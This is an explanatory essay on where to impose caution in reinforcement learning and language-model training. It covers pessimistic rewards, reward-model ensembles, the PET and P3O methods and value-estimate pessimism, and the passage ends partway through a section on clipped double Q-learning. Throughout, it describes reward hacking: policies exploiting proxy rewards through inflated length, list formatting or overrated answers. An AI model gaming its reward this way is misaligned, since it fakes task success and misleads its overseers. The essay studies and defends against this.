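# Where to Impose Caution in Reinforcement Learning and Language Model Training

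## What a learning system optimises and where caution can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase those rewards. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots and play games, and since 2022 they have used it at scale to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

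Reinforcement learning trains a program to increase whatever number its designers supply as the reward. That number may not measure what they want well, and the program's predictions of future reward may be wrong. Selecting for high scores will also select scores that are high because of these errors.

Caution here means any deliberate device that makes a learner give doubtful or bad outcomes more weight than they would have in an estimated average, or that keeps the learner close to known behaviour. A designer can apply it at four points, or placements: in the learner's reward, in its estimates of future value, in a policy regulariser (a penalty for departing from some known behaviour), or in decoding and sampling, which is how people draw and select outputs after training.

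### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat to introduce most of the vocabulary. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and training changes this rule.

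Suppose the room is at 67°F and the untrained policy picks "on" or "off" with equal probability. (The numbers from here on are invented.) It picks "on", the room warms to 69°F, and it receives a reward of 1.

One reward is not the goal, though. The goal is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Since the learner cannot see the future, it keeps a value estimate, a prediction of the return. V(s) is the predicted return from a state s, and Q(s, a), the Q-value, is the predicted return from taking action a in that state. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard relation between one Q-value and the next, the Bellman equation:

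Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is an average. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what follows.

A learning algorithm uses this equation to correct its estimates. Suppose the current estimate for "on at 67°F" is 4.5, the estimate for what follows at 69°F is 5, and γ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The old estimate is 1.0 below that, so the learner moves it part of the way, perhaps to 4.6. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the 5 used in the correction is itself an estimate. If the 5 is wrong, the error passes back to the estimate for 67°F, and on later steps to the states before that.

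Then the policy changes. Suppose "off at 67°F" has an estimate of 3.4. The coin-flip policy averages 4.0 in this state, so "on" beats the average by 0.6. This difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is called the advantage. A policy-gradient algorithm shifts the policy's parameters in proportion to the advantage, making actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. An actor-critic method maintains both a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic.

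After many such steps, developers freeze the parameters and deploy the policy. The policy is a set of probabilities, so they must still choose how to sample from it. With a language model, they can sample one answer, or sample N answers and return the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N.

All this assumes that the learner can try things out. In offline reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards, recorded while some other policy (the behaviour policy) chose the actions. In medicine, for example, Levine and colleagues point out that there are many treatment histories to learn from, but letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable.

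### The same step in a language model

Text generation fits this scheme well. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the correspondence in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The next state is the old one with the token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is usually zero until the response ends, and the discount factor is usually 1. Lambert also describes a coarser view, in which the entire response is one action and no state follows it. Researchers call this one-step task a bandit problem.

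The larger difference lies in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that an annotator prefers response i to response j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores that the reward model assigns. The policy then trains on those scores. They are a proxy reward: the number the system is actually optimised for. The true reward, what the designers care about, does not appear anywhere in the training loop.

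RLHF also begins from a capable pretrained model, which the designers would like not to wreck. So the usual objective has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy in training, and π_ref the reference policy, typically a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π often gives responses that π_ref rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

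Designers can do without a reward model when a program can check the answer. A verifiable reward is typically 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Lambert notes that many reasoning pipelines built on such rewards switch off the KL penalty. These checks are still proxies. For example, code can pass its unit tests and still fail on cases that the test writer did not think of.

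The critic is the part whose use has varied most. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, trains a critic that predicts a value at every token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If one response out of four is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct one lies 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation and uses the result as the advantage. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that every token in a response therefore shares one advantage, and that a group whose responses all earn the same reward contributes nothing.

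GRPO therefore has no learned value estimate in which to place caution. This matters in practice because Yang and colleagues find that critic-free methods dominate current language-model training, though that may be changing. Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally leads when each update uses few responses, while GRPO often matches or overtakes it with larger batches. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a critic-based recipe that matches or beats a group baseline with one response per prompt, partly by limiting the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards.

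Even when an algorithm has a critic, the effect of making it pessimistic depends on how the algorithm uses it. *Le Critique* (2026) distinguishes using a critic as a baseline, which is subtracted from the observed return to reduce noise, from using it to supply bootstrap targets. Lowering a baseline by the same amount for every action in a state leaves the average policy update unchanged, but lowering a bootstrap target can change which actions look good. So a pessimistic critic directly affects the policy only if it supplies bootstrap targets or ranks actions itself.

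### How maximisation finds errors

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and a learner estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will be about 1.5 on average. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by about 1.5 on average, and the overestimate grows with the number of actions. Checking the estimates one at a time would not reveal the problem, because it comes from selecting the highest.

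Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the version for rewards. Let the proxy reward equal the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normal. Then each extra unit of proxy reward brings, on average, only

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

units of true reward. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, half of every gain is illusory. This is a fairly benign picture, because the true reward lags behind the proxy but never turns down.

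"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" is an early systematic measurement of proxy reward rising while true reward falls, and its design has become a template. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which they held back for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies, using PPO or best-of-N, and recorded the gold model's scores for the results. The gold score first rose and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising.

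They fitted curves to this. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

- for best-of-N: d(α − β·d)
- for reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

where α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model (this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above). The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The form held up in a real test: the team chose it on data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparison data both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

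Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, so a given KL distance does not mean the same thing under both methods. Adding an explicit KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold score obtainable at a given KL distance, though they warn that this finding could be sensitive to their settings. A bigger reservation is that the gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies. Human judgements may differ from a reward model's scores in ways that another reward model's scores do not.

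A newer study gives the turning point a firmer footing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeat the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They prove, for a simplified model of response selection, that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

with M the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K the allowed KL divergence. Their experiments fit this closely. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit, so extra optimisation beyond about log M buys nothing and risks a decline. The logarithm is a harsh master. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles it, which raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent.

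Value estimates suffer from the same selection effect, and bootstrapping compounds it. The Bellman target requires a Q-value for whatever action the policy would take next, but a fixed dataset may contain no example of that action. If the estimate is much too high, training moves the policy towards that action. An online learner would try the action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't do this, as Levine and colleagues explain, so errors build up from one update to the next. They reproduce an experiment by Kumar and others on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in which an actor-critic method trained on fixed data first improved and then got sharply worse. More data generally did not prevent the collapse.

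That last detail separates the problem from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and the standard fix is more data. Lambert makes the same distinction for language models. An overfitted model fails on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised model improves at the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy is the wrong task. Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens that a model repeats because the reward model scores them highly.

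### Three motives for caution

People who ask for more caution may want quite different things.

Some of them doubt the estimates. Their remedy is pessimism, which means acting on a low but plausible estimate of reward or value instead of the best single estimate. In its simplest form the learner replaces each estimate with

estimate − k × uncertainty

for some positive k, and then maximises as before. An action with a high but shaky score now has to compete with actions whose scores are lower and well supported. As evidence accumulates the uncertainty shrinks, and the pessimism goes away with it.

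How uncertain a learner is depends on coverage, which is how much probability the dataset or the reference policy gives to the good behaviour one hopes to find. An online learner can improve its coverage by exploring. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of theoretical guarantees, Steier (2025) describes an offline learner as inheriting its coverage and being unable to improve it, so that it has to rely on pessimism for protection. Pessimism does not create information, so if the data give no support at all to the situations that a better policy would reach, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

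Aversion to losses, unlike aversion to uncertainty, can persist when the odds are known. Suppose large trials have established beyond dispute that a treatment helps nine patients in ten and kills the tenth. A doctor may still refuse to use it. Similarly, a loss-averse learner gives bad outcomes extra weight because they are bad. More data on the odds will not remove that extra weight, and should not.

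The remaining motive is to stay near known behaviour, which requires no measure of uncertainty and no particular attitude to losses. Engineers have observed the reference policy in use, so its failures are at least familiar. Estimates also tend to be most reliable near that policy, which is why this motive so often appears alongside doubt about the estimates. The drawback, as Levine and colleagues explain, is that the known behaviour and everything close to it may be much worse than the best policy the data could support.

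A single method can address one reason for caution but not another. A KL penalty is the same for a given departure from the reference policy, however uncertain the resulting reward is. Subtracting an uncertainty term from the reward does nothing about a well-measured risk of catastrophe, beyond what the average reward already accounts for.

### One prompt, three answers

A small example makes the differences concrete. One prompt has three possible answers:

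| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

The uncertainty is a margin of error on the proxy reward, in the same units. The proxy is exactly right for A and B but far too high for C, perhaps because annotators rarely saw answers like it. The margin of 0.60 on C indicates a problem but is smaller than the actual error of 0.9. Real uncertainty estimates can also be too small.

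Sampling from the reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.574. A policy that maximises the proxy always answers C and earns 0.1. The best available policy always answers B and earns 0.7. A useful form of caution should therefore do better than 0.574. Avoiding C is not enough, since a policy that always answers A earns only 0.5.

Under the reference policy, the proxy averages 0.583 against a true average of 0.574. That error is only 0.009, so an evaluation on ordinary samples would have given almost no warning of the problem. Under the policy that maximises the proxy, the error is 0.9. The reward model is the same in both cases, but the reference policy gives the answer it overrates once in a hundred draws, while the maximising policy always gives it, which makes the error a hundred times as large.

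The three motives concern different columns. Doubt concerns the uncertainty column, where C stands out. The wish to stay near known behaviour concerns the reference probabilities, which also count against C but favour A over B, although B is better. Aversion to losses depends on how bad the outcomes are, which the proxy column does not show, since it ranks C as the best answer.

The example has a single action and nothing after it, so the value of an answer is just its reward, and caution in the reward is the same as caution in the value estimate. The two can differ only when actions have consequences at later steps.

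Three tests help to compare the placements: whether training converges and on which policy, how quickly the system learns from a negative signal (a bad outcome, a low reward or a wrong answer), and how well it resists reward hacking. Each test takes a somewhat different form at each placement.

| Placement | What caution alters | Convergence | Learning from bad outcomes | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
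| Reward | The score of an answer or action | Does the altered reward still favour a good policy? | Does the altered score sharpen the negative signal or blur it? | Does the measure of doubt cover the errors that training finds? |
| Value estimate | The predicted future reward | Do repeated Bellman updates settle? | How quickly does a bad outcome lower the value of earlier steps? | Do low estimates keep the policy away from untested actions? |
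| Policy regulariser | The cost of leaving the reference policy | Where do reward and penalty balance? | How far does the penalty slow the retreat from a bad habit? | Can a small departure still exploit the proxy? |
| Decoding and sampling | The choice among outputs of a finished policy | Does the result settle as the number of samples grows? | Can selection help before anyone retrains the policy? | Does selection favour overrated answers? |

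## The case for caution in the reward

Training raises the proxy reward, so it can exploit any error in that reward. People who favour putting caution in the reward conclude that the reward itself should be repaired. If doubtful answers already have low scores, an optimiser gains nothing by favouring them, and the designer can run PPO, best-of-N or any other method on the repaired scores. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) take this furthest in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, arguing that an agent can optimise a suitably pessimistic reward greedily, with no KL penalty.

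Much of the argument is criticism of that penalty. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) objects that a penalty that ignores uncertainty is hard to set well. A weak penalty lets the policy reach overrated answers, while a strong one also keeps it away from unusual answers that deserve their high scores. Correcting each answer's score individually should avoid this trade-off.

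### Subtracting the doubt

The simplest repair is pessimism in its basic form, applied to the estimated reward r̂:

r̂(x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

where u is the uncertainty and λ its price per unit. (Designers also write the KL divergence into the reward, enlarge penalties for losses or fine detected hacks, but none of these requires an estimate of uncertainty.)

In the example with three answers, λ = 1 gives A a score of 0.45, B 0.60 and C 0.40, so B wins, as it should. The choice of λ doesn't have to be precise here, since any value between 0.6 and 4 selects B. Below 0.6, the overrated answer C still wins. Above 4, A wins because its slightly lower uncertainty outweighs B's higher reward.

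Errors in the measure of uncertainty matter much more. If the method had given C an uncertainty of 0.10, the same as B's, C would score 0.90 and win. No value of λ could make B win, because B and C would receive the same penalty.

Researchers used this subtraction in offline reinforcement learning before they applied it to language models. Two methods learn a simulator of the environment from the fixed dataset and train a policy inside it, where the policy may exploit the simulator's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an estimate of the simulator's error from the reward at every step. They prove that the resulting policy can do as well as any policy that keeps to situations where this estimate is small. Kidambi and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they train several simulators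 and compare their predictions of the next state. If two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the simulated episode moves to a HALT state with a negative reward and stays there. Everywhere else the policy can improve, even through situations that the dataset does not contain but the simulators can predict.

Both methods lower the reward to account for uncertainty about the next state, so that an ordinary planning algorithm can use the result. In language model training, the next state is always known and the uncertainty is in the reward itself, so caution can be applied to the reward directly.

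### Reward models that disagree

A standard reward model returns one number with no margin of error. The usual way to get a margin is to train several reward models and see how far apart their scores are. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on identical data, varying only the random initialisation of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, R₅:

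- the mean
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

They do not count the mean as conservative, because one badly inflated score can still pull it up.

The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, but the team also ran it with a quarter of the preference labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples and used the pessimistic score to select among them. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75 per cent higher than the average for single reward models, although using the plain mean did eventually lead to overoptimisation.

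The PPO results give less support to the claim that a pessimistic reward works with any optimiser. Without a KL penalty, both pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did reduce performance. On this evidence, a pessimistic reward replaces most of the KL penalty but not all of it.

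Ensembles also use more memory and compute, since every member must be stored and must score every answer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as the reason to look for uncertainty estimates that can be added to an already trained reward model. One option is a distributional reward model, which outputs a range of possible rewards with probabilities. A Bayesian last layer, for example, keeps a single network but treats the weights of its final layer as uncertain, which yields a mean and a variance for each answer in one pass. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) instead fits the quantiles of the reward directly, and a designer can then train on the low ones.

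The spread of such a distribution may reflect a shortage of data or annotators who value the same answer differently. If annotators disagree, more labels will not narrow the spread, and training on a low quantile is closer to aversion to losses than to doubt about the estimate.

### One formula behind the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three ensemble rules from one expression.

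Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for one answer. Imagine an adversary who may replace p with a worse distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To solve this, define a version of p tilted towards low rewards, Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

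r = β log p(r) − β log Q\*(r) − β log Z

Substitute this for r inside the braces. The terms in log p cancel, which leaves β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log Z. The KL term is smallest, at zero, when Q = Q\*, so that is the adversary's best choice, and

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to move away from p, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, moving costs almost nothing, and the effective reward falls to the minimum. In between, the formula expands to

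r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + further terms

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance. For a normal distribution the further terms vanish, which leaves the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2β).

The variance rule can be badly wrong for other distributions. If eight members of a ten-member ensemble score an answer 1 and the other two score it 0, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
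|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score far below every member's, which nothing in the ensemble can justify. Hahami and colleagues show the same effect in a similar ensemble. They still recommend the variance rule as a default, because small ensembles provide too little data to estimate much else. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

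The derivation supports the strong position less than it might seem to, because it does not determine how pessimistic to be without a KL penalty. In the ordinary RLHF objective, β is also the weight on the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and Hahami and colleagues set the two coefficients equal for simplicity. If a designer kept them equal and dropped the KL penalty, β would be 0 and the formula would reduce to the minimum.

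It also does not show that uncertainty must lower a score. The same authors derive β log E_p[exp(r/β)] from a Bayesian starting point without the adversary, and in that formula uncertainty raises the score. So the pessimism comes from assuming an adversary. The best defence of that assumption is probably that optimisation acts like an adversary, since it selects the answers whose scores are too high.

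### Training a reward against its exploiter

An ensemble first measures doubt and then subtracts it. Xu and colleagues skip the measurement. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), starts with an ordinary reward model. It then looks for one that still explains the human preferences but gives as low a score as possible to the policy that exploits it:

min over r, max over π of { V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + β · L(r) }

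V_r(π) is the average reward of policy π under reward model r, and L(r) is the error with which r predicts the preference data. β is the weight on fitting the data, so a larger β means less pessimism. The reference policy's score appears because preference data determine only differences between rewards.

Two-sided training of this kind tends to be unstable, since the policy has to chase a reward that keeps changing. Xu and colleagues avoid training a policy at all. Their exploiter is best-of-n sampling from a fixed model. Among all ways of choosing one of n samples, picking the highest-scoring one by definition achieves the most reward, so the exploiter is up to date as soon as the reward model changes. One round of PET has four steps:

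1. Take a batch of prompts with their human preference labels.
2. For each prompt, draw 64 answers from the fixed model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Draw one answer from the reference policy.
4. Adjust the reward model to lower the kept answer's score relative to the reference answer's, while still predicting the labels in the batch.

The labels limit the damage in the last step when they support the kept answer's high score, because lowering that score then makes the predictions worse. If the labels have no bearing on that answer, they don't limit how far its score can fall.

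If the true reward is among the reward models considered, best-of-n sampling on the PET reward is guaranteed to do nearly as well as best-of-n sampling on any other reward, as long as the preference data cover the resulting policy. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of preference pairs.

The main experiment used Reddit posts that the model had to summarise. The policy and the reward model had about a billion parameters each, and a larger language model judged every summary against one that a person had written. With best-of-64, moving from the ordinary reward to the PET reward raised the win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. The team then trained policies with PPO, with and without a KL penalty:

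| Reward | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | Final KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, but the policy trained on the PET reward did not. This is good evidence that the penalty is not the only way to prevent collapse. The evidence that PET does better than an ordinary reward with a KL penalty is weaker. Over two random seeds, the win rates were 41.4 and 40.5 per cent, though PET won 57 per cent of direct comparisons. In a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 96.1 on average, with a standard error of 2.2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, scored 95.0.

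The theory also does not cover the headline result, because its guarantee applies only to best-of-n policies. Best-of-64 can move at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, in KL divergence from the model it samples, while the PPO policy ended up 114 away from the reference policy. The PET reward held up far beyond the region in which training had tested it, which is encouraging. A later version of the work, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, adds that the PET reward shows little of the usual bias towards long answers.

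### Pessimism about preferences

Gupta and colleagues apply a similar idea to settings where there may be no underlying reward. They use a preference function, which gives the probability that a person prefers one answer to another. Unlike a single score per answer, this function can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The policy is trained to win comparisons against an opponent policy. To make the training pessimistic, they take all the preference functions that fit the data almost as well as the best one, and optimize the policy for the worst case among them.

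Applied naively to preferences, pessimism backfires. Suppose the data show that people always prefer answer 1 to answer 2, and contain no comparisons with answer 3. A policy that always gives answer 1 has a guaranteed win rate of zero, because the opponent can play answer 3, and the worst preference function has answer 3 beat answer 1 every time. Always giving answer 3 fails in the same way against answer 1. The guaranteed win rate is half the smaller of the probabilities of answers 1 and 3, so the best policy gives each of them half the time and guarantees a win rate of 0.25. Pessimism has therefore led the policy to give an answer that nobody has evaluated half the time. Pessimism about a reward would avoid this, because the unseen answer would get a low score.

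Their remedy is to restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover. Answer 3 is then unavailable to it, and always giving answer 1 is the right choice again. They prove that the true preference for the resulting policy over any covered policy is at least

1/2 − 2√(Cε)

where C sets how far a covered policy may stray from the data, and ε is the most that the plausible preference functions can disagree on the data.

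The practical algorithm, P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimisation), approximates this. It keeps a policy, a preference model and an opponent, which is a moving average of the policy's past versions, optionally mixed with the policy that produced the data. Each step updates the policy to win more often against the opponent, subject to a KL penalty. It also updates the preference model to make the policy win less often, subject to a penalty for departing from its original predictions on the data. It then updates the moving average. PRPO is the same algorithm with preferences computed from a reward model by the Bradley–Terry formula. Both algorithms keep a KL penalty on the policy, so running them does not test the claim that the penalty is unnecessary.

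On the summarisation task, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge, P3O's best policy won 65 per cent of comparisons with DPO's and 63 per cent with that of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. More tellingly, REINFORCE inflated the length of its summaries even though it stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence than the two pessimistic methods, P3O and PRPO. Their summaries settled at about the length of those people had preferred. Distance from the reference policy is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a policy is exploiting the reward.

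The results were less clear on the helpful-assistant task, which used models of 8 billion parameters. Nash-EMA, a preference-based method without pessimism, beat P3O in 67 per cent of the judge's comparisons. Nash-EMA's answers were much longer, and more than half were formatted as lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked the judge to value conciseness as well, the pessimistic methods did far better against it. This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the ranking depend on the judge's instructions. Gupta and colleagues left the mixture with the data policy out of both language-model experiments, on the grounds that the data and reference policies were similar. They tested the fix for the problem with answer 3 separately only in small simulations with three possible answers.

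### When reward models are wrong together

In the worked example, C wins if the ensemble members agree on its inflated score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of how often this happens in practice. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models per task, for 25 per task in total. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary validation data. But when one of them selected the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs rated the selected answers much lower than models from the same run did. Models that share a pretraining run therefore share many of their errors, and ensembles drawn from different runs worked better than ensembles drawn from a single run.

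Even those ensembles missed some flaws, because every member gave the flawed outputs high scores. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) makes the objection precise. It treats each reward model as a random draw from a training procedure. Let r̄ be the average of the rewards the procedure would produce over infinitely many runs. The paper proves that, as the number of models n grows, the true reward earned by a policy optimised for their mean approaches that earned by a policy optimised for r̄, with a gap of order 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore recovers the ideal policy if r̄ equals the true reward, but if the procedure has a systematic bias,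 the ensemble converges at the same rate on the policy for the biased reward.

So ensembles help against errors that differ from run to run, but adding members doesn't help with errors they all share. The theorem also doesn't justify dropping the KL penalty, because it assumes a policy that is optimal under one. The constant in the bound can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible size of a reward. With R = 1, that is about 7 when β is 1 and nearly five billion when β is 0.1. These are worst cases, but they suggest that averaging protects least when the KL penalty is weakest.

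The theorem concerns the mean, and a defender of pessimism can reply that subtracting disagreement does more than averaging. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, disagreement between reward models grew during RLHF, especially with weak KL penalties, so it can signal that a policy is producing answers unlike those the reward models were trained on. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If every model adds 0.5 to answers formatted as lists, the scores are the same as if lists really were better by 0.5. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as human labels or a check of the final answer, or some further assumption.

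They also put a number on the overlap. If the errors of J equally accurate judges have an average correlation ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Four real reward models came out at about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks just like an error the others share.

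In another test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that a group of five judges inflated the selected answers' scores less than single judges did, and chose slightly better answers. Taking the minimum of the judges' scores or penalising uncertainty did not lead to detectably better answers than taking the plain mean. The test used only 120 prompts and a model that solved about 3 per cent of the problems, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

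The objection applies only partly to PET and P3O, because they search among all reward or preference functions that fit the data, including ones that no random seed would have produced. Eisenstein and colleagues object that such a search accounts only for the limited number of preference pairs, not for the limits of what the pretrained model can represent. Annotators can also be biased. If they consistently prefer longer answers regardless of quality, every function that fits their labels will overrate length.

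### Good answers that pessimism discards

The opposite worry is that a cautious reward will rule out the answers a designer most wants to find. In the worked example, when λ exceeds 4, the familiar answer A scores higher than the better answer B. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum can reduce performance for this reason. In PET, adding a second precaution, a KL penalty, to the already pessimistic reward lowered the win rate.

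Xu and colleagues reply that the degree of pessimism is adjustable, and that their requirement to fit the preference data limits it. That protects good answers that resemble those in the data, but not good answers that the data don't cover. The guarantees for PET and P3O also apply only to comparisons with policies that the data cover. In the small simulations by Gupta and colleagues, methods without pessimism could do better when the rarely sampled answer was the best one.

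In the worked example, suppose answers like C sometimes deserve their proxy reward of 1.0 and otherwise have a true reward of 0.1. Choosing B earns 0.7 for certain, so choosing C earns more on average only if C deserves its score more than two-thirds of the time. A designer who has no idea how often that happens has a fair case for choosing B. Labelling a few dozen answers like C would give an estimate of the rate, and training on those labels should also reduce the uncertainty that counts against such answers.

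## The case for caution in value estimates

Correcting the reward does not remove the errors that arise later, when the learner estimates one value from another (bootstrapping). If the learner overrates an action near the end of a task, it also overrates the decisions that lead to that action. People who favour caution in value estimates want to apply it where these errors accumulate. Low estimates spread backwards in the same way, so the learner can avoid a doubtful situation several steps before reaching it.

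The example with three answers shows this if we add one earlier choice. The learner can take a safe outcome worth 0.65, which ends the task, or enter the state where it must pick A, B or C. Entering brings no reward of its own, and there is no discounting.

| Learner | Estimated value of entering | What it does | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | 1.00 (from C) | Enters and picks C | 0.10 |
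| Subtracts the uncertainty | 0.60 (from B) | Takes the safe outcome | 0.65 |
| Has the true rewards | 0.70 (from B) | Enters and picks B | 0.70 |

Pessimism gains 0.55 over the learner without caution and loses 0.05 compared with perfect information.

Subtracting the uncertainty from the reward would have had the same effect, because ordinary Bellman updates also carry lowered rewards back to earlier states. The reason to apply caution separately to value estimates is that they can contain errors that are not in any reward, such as those from a network's poor fit or a wrong prediction of what follows an action.

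### Taking the lower of two critics

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, show how such errors add up. A neural network never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, so each update leaves some residual error δ. Substituting the equation into itself step by step gives

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = E[ Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ (rᵢ − δᵢ) ]

where the sum runs over all steps i from t onwards. The estimate therefore contains the discounted sum of every later error. With γ = 0.99, a constant error of only 0.01 per step adds up to 1 over a long task.

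The actor favours actions whose values happen to be too high, so these errors tend not to cancel out, and the overestimates feed back into the next update. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this overestimation can happen in actor-critic methods and measured it in simulated robots.

Their remedy, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in the target for both:

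y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

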